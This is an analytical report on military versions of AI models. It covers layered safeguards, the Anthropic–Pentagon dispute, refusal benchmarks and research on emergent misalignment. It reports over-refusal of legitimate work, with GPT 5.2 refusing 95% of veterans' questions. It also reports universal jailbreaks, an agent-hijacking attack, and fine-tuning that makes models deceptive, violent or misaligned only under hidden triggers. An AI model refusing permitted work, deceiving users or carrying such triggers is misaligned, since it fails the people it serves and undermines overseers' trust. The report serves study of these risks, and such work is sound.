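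No developer has published rates like these for a government model, and multiplying them works only if the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker wrote that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing models and so bypass any guardrails a developer adds. "Always" may be too strong, but the multiplication would be wrong even if attacks transferred only some of the time. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* raises a related doubt about the safety stack that OpenAI relies on, and that OpenAI has accused other labs of weakening in their own systems. It notes that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, for the AI systems they tested.

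A safeguard that is itself an AI system may share the weaknesses of the model it guards. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute published an attack called "Friendly Fire", in which an AI agent asked to scan software for security holes could run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are also weak evidence of overlap. The outer safeguards cut the share of attack requests that Sol fulfilled from 2.0% to 1.5%, so they stopped only a quarter of the requests that the model's training had let through. A separate layer that caught nine in ten of those requests would have cut the share to 0.2%. But OpenAI may have made the outer safeguards lenient on purpose, and the drop could be partly due to chance.

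Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss makes the original protection much weaker. Suppose that 2% of harmful requests come in a disguise that defeats all three safeguards, while each still misses one in ten overall. About one harmful request in 50 then gets through, twenty times as many as in the independent case. Removing the classifier and weakening the training as before raises this to about one in 17, roughly a threefold increase instead of a fiftyfold one. Overlap therefore reduces the additional damage from loosening the safeguards, so critics who argue that the safeguards all share the same flaws weaken their own case that removing one is disastrous.

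An agency's safeguards may also fail together because the same leadership controls most of them. An order from that leadership could defeat the reviewers, the vetting and the contract at once, leaving the model's training as the only safeguard.

In criticizing Anthropic's two red lines, Khlaaf argues that if Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for systems that recommend targets to a person. This doesn't quite follow, because a person who checks each recommendation properly and independently is a real safeguard, and engineers often accept an unreliable part when something else catches its errors. But people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them, a habit called automation bias, which Khlaaf describes in AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one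 every 86 seconds on average, so the value of Anthropic's distinction would depend on how many people shared the checking and how carefully they did it.

### Whether refusals were ever a safety function

A defender of the government versions can reply that refusals were never a safeguard in the engineering sense. A safety function has a defined trigger, a required action and a measured failure rate. For example, a boiler's safety valve must open when pressure passes a set point. Refusals lack all three, and they often block legitimate work. On this view, a developer that reduces refusals removes an inconvenience, and engineers should not treat that as equivalent to disabling a safety valve.

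This reply is largely right, and Khlaaf and West would find it hard to reject, since they call the safeguards that come out of AI red-teaming "insufficient and brittle". But if refusals never provided assurance, the model had no assurance for military work to begin with, and the developer can't claim to have preserved an earlier level of safety.

Refusals kept the model out of some uses that nobody had tested it for, so removing them calls for evidence about how it performs in those uses. An engineer would likewise want to see calculations before anyone raised a bridge's weight limit, even though the limit doesn't make the bridge any stronger. The argument about assurance is strongest in this form because it doesn't depend on refusals being reliable. The amount of evidence needed depends on the use, from a modest amount for summarising documents stamped Secret to a lot for helping to plan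 a strike.

The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) traces the dispute partly to Anthropic's idea that safety is built into the model. That idea makes the argument harder to settle, because a customer who needs fewer refusals seems to be asking for less safety, even when the refusals were mistakes. The engineering definition avoids this problem because it defines safety relative to a particular use.

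### Testing by the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI could also answer that they supply a component and the Pentagon builds the system. The maker of a jet engine doesn't certify the whole aircraft, and a developer can't easily test a model for missions it isn't allowed to know about. The Pentagon has the intercepted messages, the linguists and the authority to decide what risk is acceptable. Its 2025 contracts with four developers, obtained by The Intercept, also allow it to share benchmark datasets for its own uses, and testing a model for a specific use would require that sort of data.

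This is a normal way to divide the work, and it answers the objection that a developer must prove its model safe for every mission. But it only helps if the customer does its share. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the Pentagon's old barriers to adopting AI were overdue for removal, but they doubt that it has the capacity to do its share. The department's January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and required the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. By August the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match the eight vendors it cleared for classified networks in May. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to carry out the work and directed no money to it.

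Thirty days might be enough for some uses if there were people to do the testing. A model can process 30,000 intercepted messages quickly, but someone who knows the language has to grade the answers. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, or about three weeks for 20 linguists, and the next model would require the same work. The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its independent testing staff. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* quotes Khlaaf as saying that the department had recently cut its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in half, and that proper testing usually takes much longer than the 2025 contracts allowed.

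Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and by the engineers' own standard a general quiz can't settle whether a current model is fit to identify speakers. But such a wide range is still a good reason to test models on that task.

The customer also lacks some of the information it would need. Military and safety-critical projects require traceability, a record of everything that went into a system during development. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that developers of commercial models can't provide this record because they train the models on huge amounts of data from unknown sources and rely on unvetted workers. An adversary could introduce corrupted material through either. A separate military version does not solve this if the developer makes it by further training a commercial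 model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The researchers suggest looking into models built only for the military but warn that these would also make factual mistakes.

The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to speed the adoption of generative AI, called it "a technology that will never be perfect" and urged leaders to use it only where it is well suited, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026). Khlaaf and West nonetheless fault the task force for evaluating general capabilities instead of fitness for particular missions.

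The same 2025 Pentagon contracts also had the four companies provide "risk forecasting" about models that did not yet exist. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The companies know their models best, so it makes sense to ask them, but their forecasts can't replace independent testing.

### The cost of withholding a model

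Waiting for evidence can also lead to deaths. Anthropic claimed early warning of military attacks as one benefit of its first exceptions, and Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. Without a model, analysts will leave some messages unread and misread others. A safety case that covers only the model's mistakes would leave out these failures.

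Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the test of acceptable risk, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They have a point, because a flaw in a widely used model can recur in every office that uses it, whereas one translator's bad habit affects only the messages that translator reads. But an agency choosing between a model and an overworked team still needs to compare them, and it should look at their worst errors as well as their average performance.

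Moving fast also may not give the military an advantage. Khlaaf and West think that unreliable models could weaken the military by misleading commanders and giving adversaries new ways into its systems. Kane and Chaudhry want wide adoption but reach a similar conclusion, because they expect people in the field to bypass a model if nobody has worked out how it fails.

An agency can also introduce a model in stages. It could first test the model on messages its linguists have already translated, count how often it names the wrong person, and let analysts rely on it for new messages only once that count is low enough. A warning in a new message could still go unread during the weeks of testing.

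## The case that only the law should limit government use

Even after engineers have tested a model thoroughly, somebody has to decide when it is good enough for a military job and which jobs it may do at all. The Pentagon holds that elected officials and their appointees should decide this, within the law. In its view, a company may give advice or refuse to sell, but it should not add its own limits on lawful government use.

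### The Pentagon's argument

Pete Hegseth made this position policy in the January 2026 memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which required "any lawful use" terms. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave little argument for this instruction, which takes up a few lines under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The reasons emerged over the following months, in the department's dispute with Anthropic.

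The main reason is democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress funds the armed forces and can bar them from particular activities, but the public doesn't elect the chief executives of AI companies. Hegseth made this argument in February when he announced action against Anthropic, writing that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

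This argument applies even if Anthropic's rules are good. If the founders of another company opposed American support for some ally and barred the military from using their model to defend it, many people who admire Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans would be outraged. But if a supplier's conscience is reason enough to limit the lawful operations Anthropic objects to, it seems to be reason enough to limit the lawful defense of an ally too.

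Private rules also create a practical problem because somebody has to interpret them, possibly in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. An officer facing a drone swarm can't wait for a vendor's lawyers to settle what "lethal autonomous warfare" means. In a memorandum on 2 March, Michael wrote that by restricting operations more than the law does, Anthropic was trying to "grant itself an operational veto".

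The problem gets worse with more vendors. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. If each company had its own list of forbidden uses and could revise it at any time, a commander using software built on three of their models would have to comply with all three lists, whereas the same law applies to every product.

The remaining reason is reliability. Soldiers plan around their equipment, and a model that refuses a lawful task during an operation has failed them, whatever its developer intended. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that invoking national security must not end a court's review. But Thayer objected to the "operational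 uncertainty" that arises when a vendor the mission depends on keeps control over lawful military uses.

Thayer also filed a brief for the government in Anthropic's appeal. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, listed fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and only Thayer's for the government. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who might be expected to care about operational freedom, signed one of the briefs for Anthropic.

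The military would still have to follow the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the laws of war under an "any lawful use" contract. That term alone would not stop a model from refusing lawful work, and the appeals court later treated refusals trained into a model as part of the problem.

### The dispute of 2026

The talks that began in autumn 2025 had narrowed to Anthropic's two bans when Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from supplying certain sensitive systems. The department might instead invoke the Defense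 Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

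Michael's memorandum giving the reasons came afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

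### Whether Anthropic had a veto

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found little support for the charge of a veto. The district court had no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. With the real-time phone call that alarmed Michael, Anthropic was offering the Pentagon a way to get exceptions to its rules, though such a call would be useless in a firefight.

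Michael's other example was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. The records don't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

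Anthropic also can't shut down a model it has delivered, but that doesn't fully answer the Pentagon's point, because people usually obey contracts. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to Anthropic's terms, and their lawyers might well have told an officer that a use wasn't allowed.

The power this gave Anthropic depended on how quickly the Pentagon could replace Claude. A refusal would have hurt the military in February 2026, when its classified systems had no other model like Claude, but by September the Pentagon had moved most of Claude's classified work elsewhere. Any veto Anthropic had was therefore temporary. Even before the break, Hegseth had boasted of having "many other vendors to choose from", and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Once a buyer has several suppliers, a usage restriction is much more like an ordinary condition of sale.

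### Two courts and two statutes

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against it on 25 September. The courts reviewed different designations, made on the same facts but under different laws.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal agencies' supply chains |
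| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Was there such a risk? | No basis to suspect Anthropic of sabotage | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | No violation, because the exclusion followed from refusing a contract term |
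| Fair procedure | Anthropic was entitled to notice and a hearing beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor boycott struck down | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the district court's final ruling, the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

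The government also had not behaved as though it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to commandeer Claude, and Michael was still negotiating to buy it after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining justification was a loss of trust in Anthropic, and Michael had attributed much of that loss to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out.

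The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude because it was unsure whether the model "would perform as needed and intended", whether or not anyone intended sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude not to do certain things, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation that was already under way. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail.

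This step is remarkable because it treats ordinary safety training, which Anthropic describes openly, as evidence of a supply-chain risk. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a description that also fits ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI publicly promises that any model it supplies to the Pentagon will have safety training. Anthropic stood out because it had refused the contract term, and perhaps because it had said so in public.

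The majority's facts also look weaker beside Lin's. The only incident of refusals that the government kept citing in Lin's court was at the CDC and involved the commercial version of Claude. The "dispute" over the overseas operation appears to be the executive's remark, which Amodei had already disowned. Still, an appeals court can uphold a national security judgment that it would not have made itself. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

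The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as referring to covert attacks, and a company that bargains openly over its terms is not making one. The other law's terms, "any person" and "manipulate", are broader, and a developer that trains a model to refuse a task has arguably manipulated how it works. But that reading would also cover any manufacturer that designs a product, and "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

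The courts' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. In California, the government said it was concerned that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have protected the company. If Lin was right, the refusal can't have been the government's only reason.

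Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The exclusion stands while the request is pending, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

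### What a developer may still refuse

Neither court held that a developer must sell the government a model without limits, or that the government must buy one with limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendor, and the order let it end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The D.C. Circuit upheld a decision to stop using a product, which is different from forcing a company to supply it. This dispute has not tested whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to do that.

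The courts differed over what the government may do to a developer beyond ceasing to do business with it. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential may lose both its own contract and its subcontracts on the department's systems. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Anthropic could survive this, but a start-up with one large defence customer might not, so the right to refuse may be of little use to many companies.

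The government has described the designation's reach more narrowly than Hegseth did in February. Its lawyers told Lin's court that Pentagon contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, and they conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to cut all commercial ties. But CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors with more uncertainty.

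The First Amendment protects what developers say about their usage limits more firmly than it protects the limits themselves. Lin held that Anthropic's public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons was protected speech. The D.C. Circuit majority did not reject that holding, but it held that the Pentagon had acted on the company's refusal, not on its support for regulating AI. A developer can therefore campaign against a use of its model, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can't expect the First Amendment to protect a contract term that forbids that use.

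### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responds that it knows how its models fail and that Claude isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A helicopter manufacturer similarly sets a maximum load without being accused of claiming a veto over the army's logistics.

Anthropic's knowledge of Claude's reliability is a good reason for the government to listen to the company, but a weaker reason to let it decide how Claude is used. An army can overload a helicopter in an emergency if its commanders accept the risk. Chauncey Starr's standard was that engineers estimate a risk and society decides whether to accept it. By that standard, Anthropic should tell the Pentagon how often Claude picks the wrong target and let people who answer to voters decide whether to accept that risk.

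Hegseth made a choice of this kind in the January memorandum to the Department of War, which says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This means roughly that adopting AI late is more dangerous than using models that don't always do what people intend. An accountable official made that judgment in a published document, as the Pentagon's theory requires. But Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and Starr's division of labour depends on the assumption that whoever accepts a risk already knows how large it is.

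The argument from the model's faults is weaker for surveillance, where the greater fear is that Claude would do the job well. The company argues that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to combine one person's purchased records into a profile. Profiling a million people would take eight million hours, or about 4,000 analysts working for a year, so no agency would attempt it without an extraordinary reason, and lawmakers never had to forbid it. A model removes that labour, but the law still treats each profile the same way, however many an agency makes.

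"Any lawful use" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. Hegseth's memorandum doesn't define the phrase, and in practice the government's own lawyers decide first, often in secret. They can be wrong for years. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a secret court, long before the public learned of it in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the programme. An "any lawful use" contract would have allowed a model to work on those records during all that time.

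The Pentagon could cite the same history in its favour. A court ruled against the programme and Congress voted to end it the following month, whereas the phone companies did not stop it.

### Whether Congress has acted

The Pentagon's side can reply that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it. A statute could require a warrant before an agency buys Americans' location records, or a human decision before a weapon kills. It would bind every agency, whichever vendor's model the agency used. A new chief executive at Anthropic could bargain away the company's bans but not a statute, and the Pentagon could not escape a statute by switching suppliers, as it did with Anthropic's bans in 2026. Anyone who supports Anthropic's two bans on their merits should prefer to see them in a statute.

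Axios reported in late April 2026 that Congress had stalled on military AI, and in July Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that there was still no law against lethal autonomous weapons. The main American rule written for such weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite. The laws of war also apply, but they mostly govern whom an attack may harm, not whether a person or a machine chooses the target. If only the law limited government use of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would therefore be bound largely by rules it sets for itself.

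Lawmakers came closer to restricting government purchases of data. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying many of the records they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The Senate never voted on it, and the bill lapsed. It would have closed much of the gap that Amodei complained of two years later, though it was not about AI.

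A defender of the Pentagon can argue that Congress had the chance to set limits, and that a software company shouldn't impose ones the Senate wouldn't pass. That is partly fair, but a bill that never reached a vote is poor evidence of what the Senate wanted. Anthropic's limits also applied only to customers who wanted its product.

Congress can only set limits on uses it knows about, and Warren's complaint about the secrecy of the May agreements suggests that it knows little. For the Anthropic designation, the statute in Lin's case required the secretary to tell the relevant committees which milder measures the department had considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six letters, but the district court found that they were identical and discussed no alternatives.

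## Whether relaxing refusals changes more than intended

The case for tailoring limits to vetted government users assumes that developers can relax a model's refusals selectively. For example, a model should be able to explain a roadside bomb to a disposal team while staying as unwilling as before to help with a nerve agent or to deceive the people it works for. Experiments since 2023 give good reason to check that assumption, although few of them involved making a model refuse less.

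### How developers adjust refusals

The simplest way to relax refusals is to give the model standing instructions that precede each request, such as a statement that its users are cleared analysts who may discuss classified documents. This doesn't change the model's parameters and is easy to reverse, but the wording around a request affects some models much more than others. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on the same biology prompts in five framings. Depending on the framing, Amazon's Nova Pro refused between 0% and 86.7% of the prompts, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least 94.4% in every framing.

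A developer can also loosen its classifiers or switch them off, which again leaves the model itself unchanged. This helps only if the classifiers are causing the refusals, as they were when Claude Fable 5 was tested on rare diseases. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that classifiers outside the model blocked nearly all the questions before it produced an answer, leaving six responses to score. Two other Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. By contrast, removing GPT-5.6 Sol's outer safeguards barely changed how often it helped with advanced cyberattack work.

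If the refusals come from the model, the developer can train it further, by showing it good answers to requests it should accept or by rewarding it for answering them. This method is the most thorough, but its effects are the hardest to limit to refusals because the parameters it changes also affect everything else the model does.

Anthropic used further training for Claude Gov, but it hasn't published the training examples or said whether it also changed the model's instructions. OpenAI used further training for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but its method for ChatGPT Mil and its national security models is not public. Google's classified deal seems to concern classifiers. Google and xAI reportedly also loosened the models themselves on the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which they could have done with new instructions or new training. xAI's method for classified networks is not public.

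### How often models refuse legitimate work

The best figures on military refusals come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions, which soldiers might commonly ask but a model might treat as unsafe. The table gives the results for some of the best-known models.

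| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded the question | Returned a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9% | 52.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
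| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |

(Some rows fall short of 100% because a model occasionally said it lacked the knowledge to answer.)

The veterans chose questions likely to provoke refusals, so these rates, such as GPT 5.2's 95%, don't apply to a soldier's ordinary questions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and they conclude that the armed forces need such models. The leading developers have since released newer models. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the wide gaps between models, because every model got the same ones. Settings also affect refusal rates. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first.

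*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none. But the researchers had reviewed the questions by hand to remove violent content, so that keywords would not trigger safety filters. A few refusals remained, apparently because of words like "engage" and "hostile intent". An army lawyer may therefore manage well with a commercial model that is nearly useless to someone studying an enemy's explosives.

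Outside military work, over-refusal also now seems to occur mainly in specialist fields. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on public collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and found few refusals on the older tests. In biology, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*. That figure is hard to dismiss, although it rests on only 12 prompts, each tried five times.

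Agencies therefore need models that refuse less often, and some models would have to change a great deal to do so. To get GPT 5.2 to answer most of the veterans' questions, a developer would have to reverse the model's usual response.

### Side effects of harmless training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that further training could weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intended it to. Training on harmful examples weakened them most, but training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened them somewhat. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a later experiment in which harmless training raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

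An agency could easily miss this kind of side effect. Its analysts will notice if the model still refuses their work requests, but they have no reason to ask it for a nerve agent recipe, so they would not find out that it had become more likely to provide one.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When they then asked the model about other things, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a survey of experts, registered in advance, failed to predict the result.

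*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The model apparently learned from the implied purpose of an answer as well as from its content. This is encouraging for developers who relax refusals, because they can write training examples in which the user clearly has a legitimate reason to ask.

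The best-known rate of misaligned answers, about 20%, is probably too high. It came from eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen beforehand, the rate was 6%. But Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with much larger tests and found that deceptive responses rose by 23.1 percentage points.

They also warn that a defence ministry that trained a model to avoid excessive refusals could inadvertently produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They didn't test that case, and their results make it look less likely than the warning suggests. Of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two consistently became misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The models also learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment,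 stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cast a wider net, with eight open models, 13 bad training sets and eight kinds of misbehaviour. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

score = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

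A model that misbehaved in 20% of responses before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The training method reached less of the Qwen model, so it may have affected that model less. Model size made no clear difference. All eight models had 70 billion parameters or fewer, so Schreiber and Goldstein's threshold of 200 billion evidently doesn't hold for every kind of bad data.

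For 12 of the 13 training sets, the researchers also trained copies of the models on good answers to the same prompts. Those copies showed almost no broad misbehaviour. This is probably the most reassuring result for a developer that retrains a model carefully, though the good answers were not meant to teach the models to refuse less.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to partly predict which questions a model will answer badly after training. The researchers used the model's internal activity before training to measure how similar each question was to the training data. The more similar the question, the worse the trained model answered it, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and misbehaviour. They take this as evidence against the popular idea that the model adopts an evil character. If the pattern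 holds for government models, side effects would be most likely in military and intelligence work, which outsiders are least able to test.

### Remedies that can hide the problem

Developers have several ways to prevent or reverse emergent misalignment, but some are less effective than they appear. In one experiment, researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity throughout training and cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports that training on about 200 harmless examples removed the effects of insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such quick repairs. It also found that a few good examples repaired a model almost at once, but it traced most of the repair to a difference in the length of the answers.

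The evidence on stopping training early is also mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that taught the task equally well and left the model better behaved.

A more serious difficulty for anyone testing a retrained model is that misalignment may appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned,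 but the figure rose to 25.0% when the instructions asked for answers laid out like code.

Models trained on the security-course version of the insecure code also looked safe until a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. By analogy, a government model might behave well on every civilian test but differently when a document is marked Secret. Nobody has reported this, but tests without such markings could not rule it out.

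### Models that refuse less

Nearly all of these experiments used deliberately bad answers, often chosen because they were known to cause trouble. A developer preparing a model for analysts would presumably use accurate answers to legitimate requests. It could also mix in its own safety examples, test the model at every stage and discard any version that went wrong. The experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not how often this happens when a developer retrains a model carefully.

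Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment because it behaved badly in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not malicious in general. A lack of refusals therefore does not by itself make a model generally malicious. The researchers then used rewards to train two versions of o3-mini to give bad answers, the ordinary one and one without safety training. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned, so later training may more easily make a model misaligned if it refuses less.

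FitzGerald and colleagues supply the only direct figures for a military model. They altered one of their firm's models so that it answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%. Its scores on other military tasks fell by only 2% on average, but its score on a test of common misconceptions fell by 13%. Refusals also fell on a separate set of non-military prompts, from about 95% in a barely altered version to 57%. When the researchers raised the answer rate to 93%, performance on military tasks dropped by about 14%.

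The loss of refusals on other subjects is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the researchers aimed their alteration at refusals in general and did not try to confine it to military subjects. They also used a shortcut, which they call a stopgap, and a large developer could use a better method. Still, a government that bought a model altered this way would lose refusals it had not asked to remove.

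### What would show that a change stayed narrow

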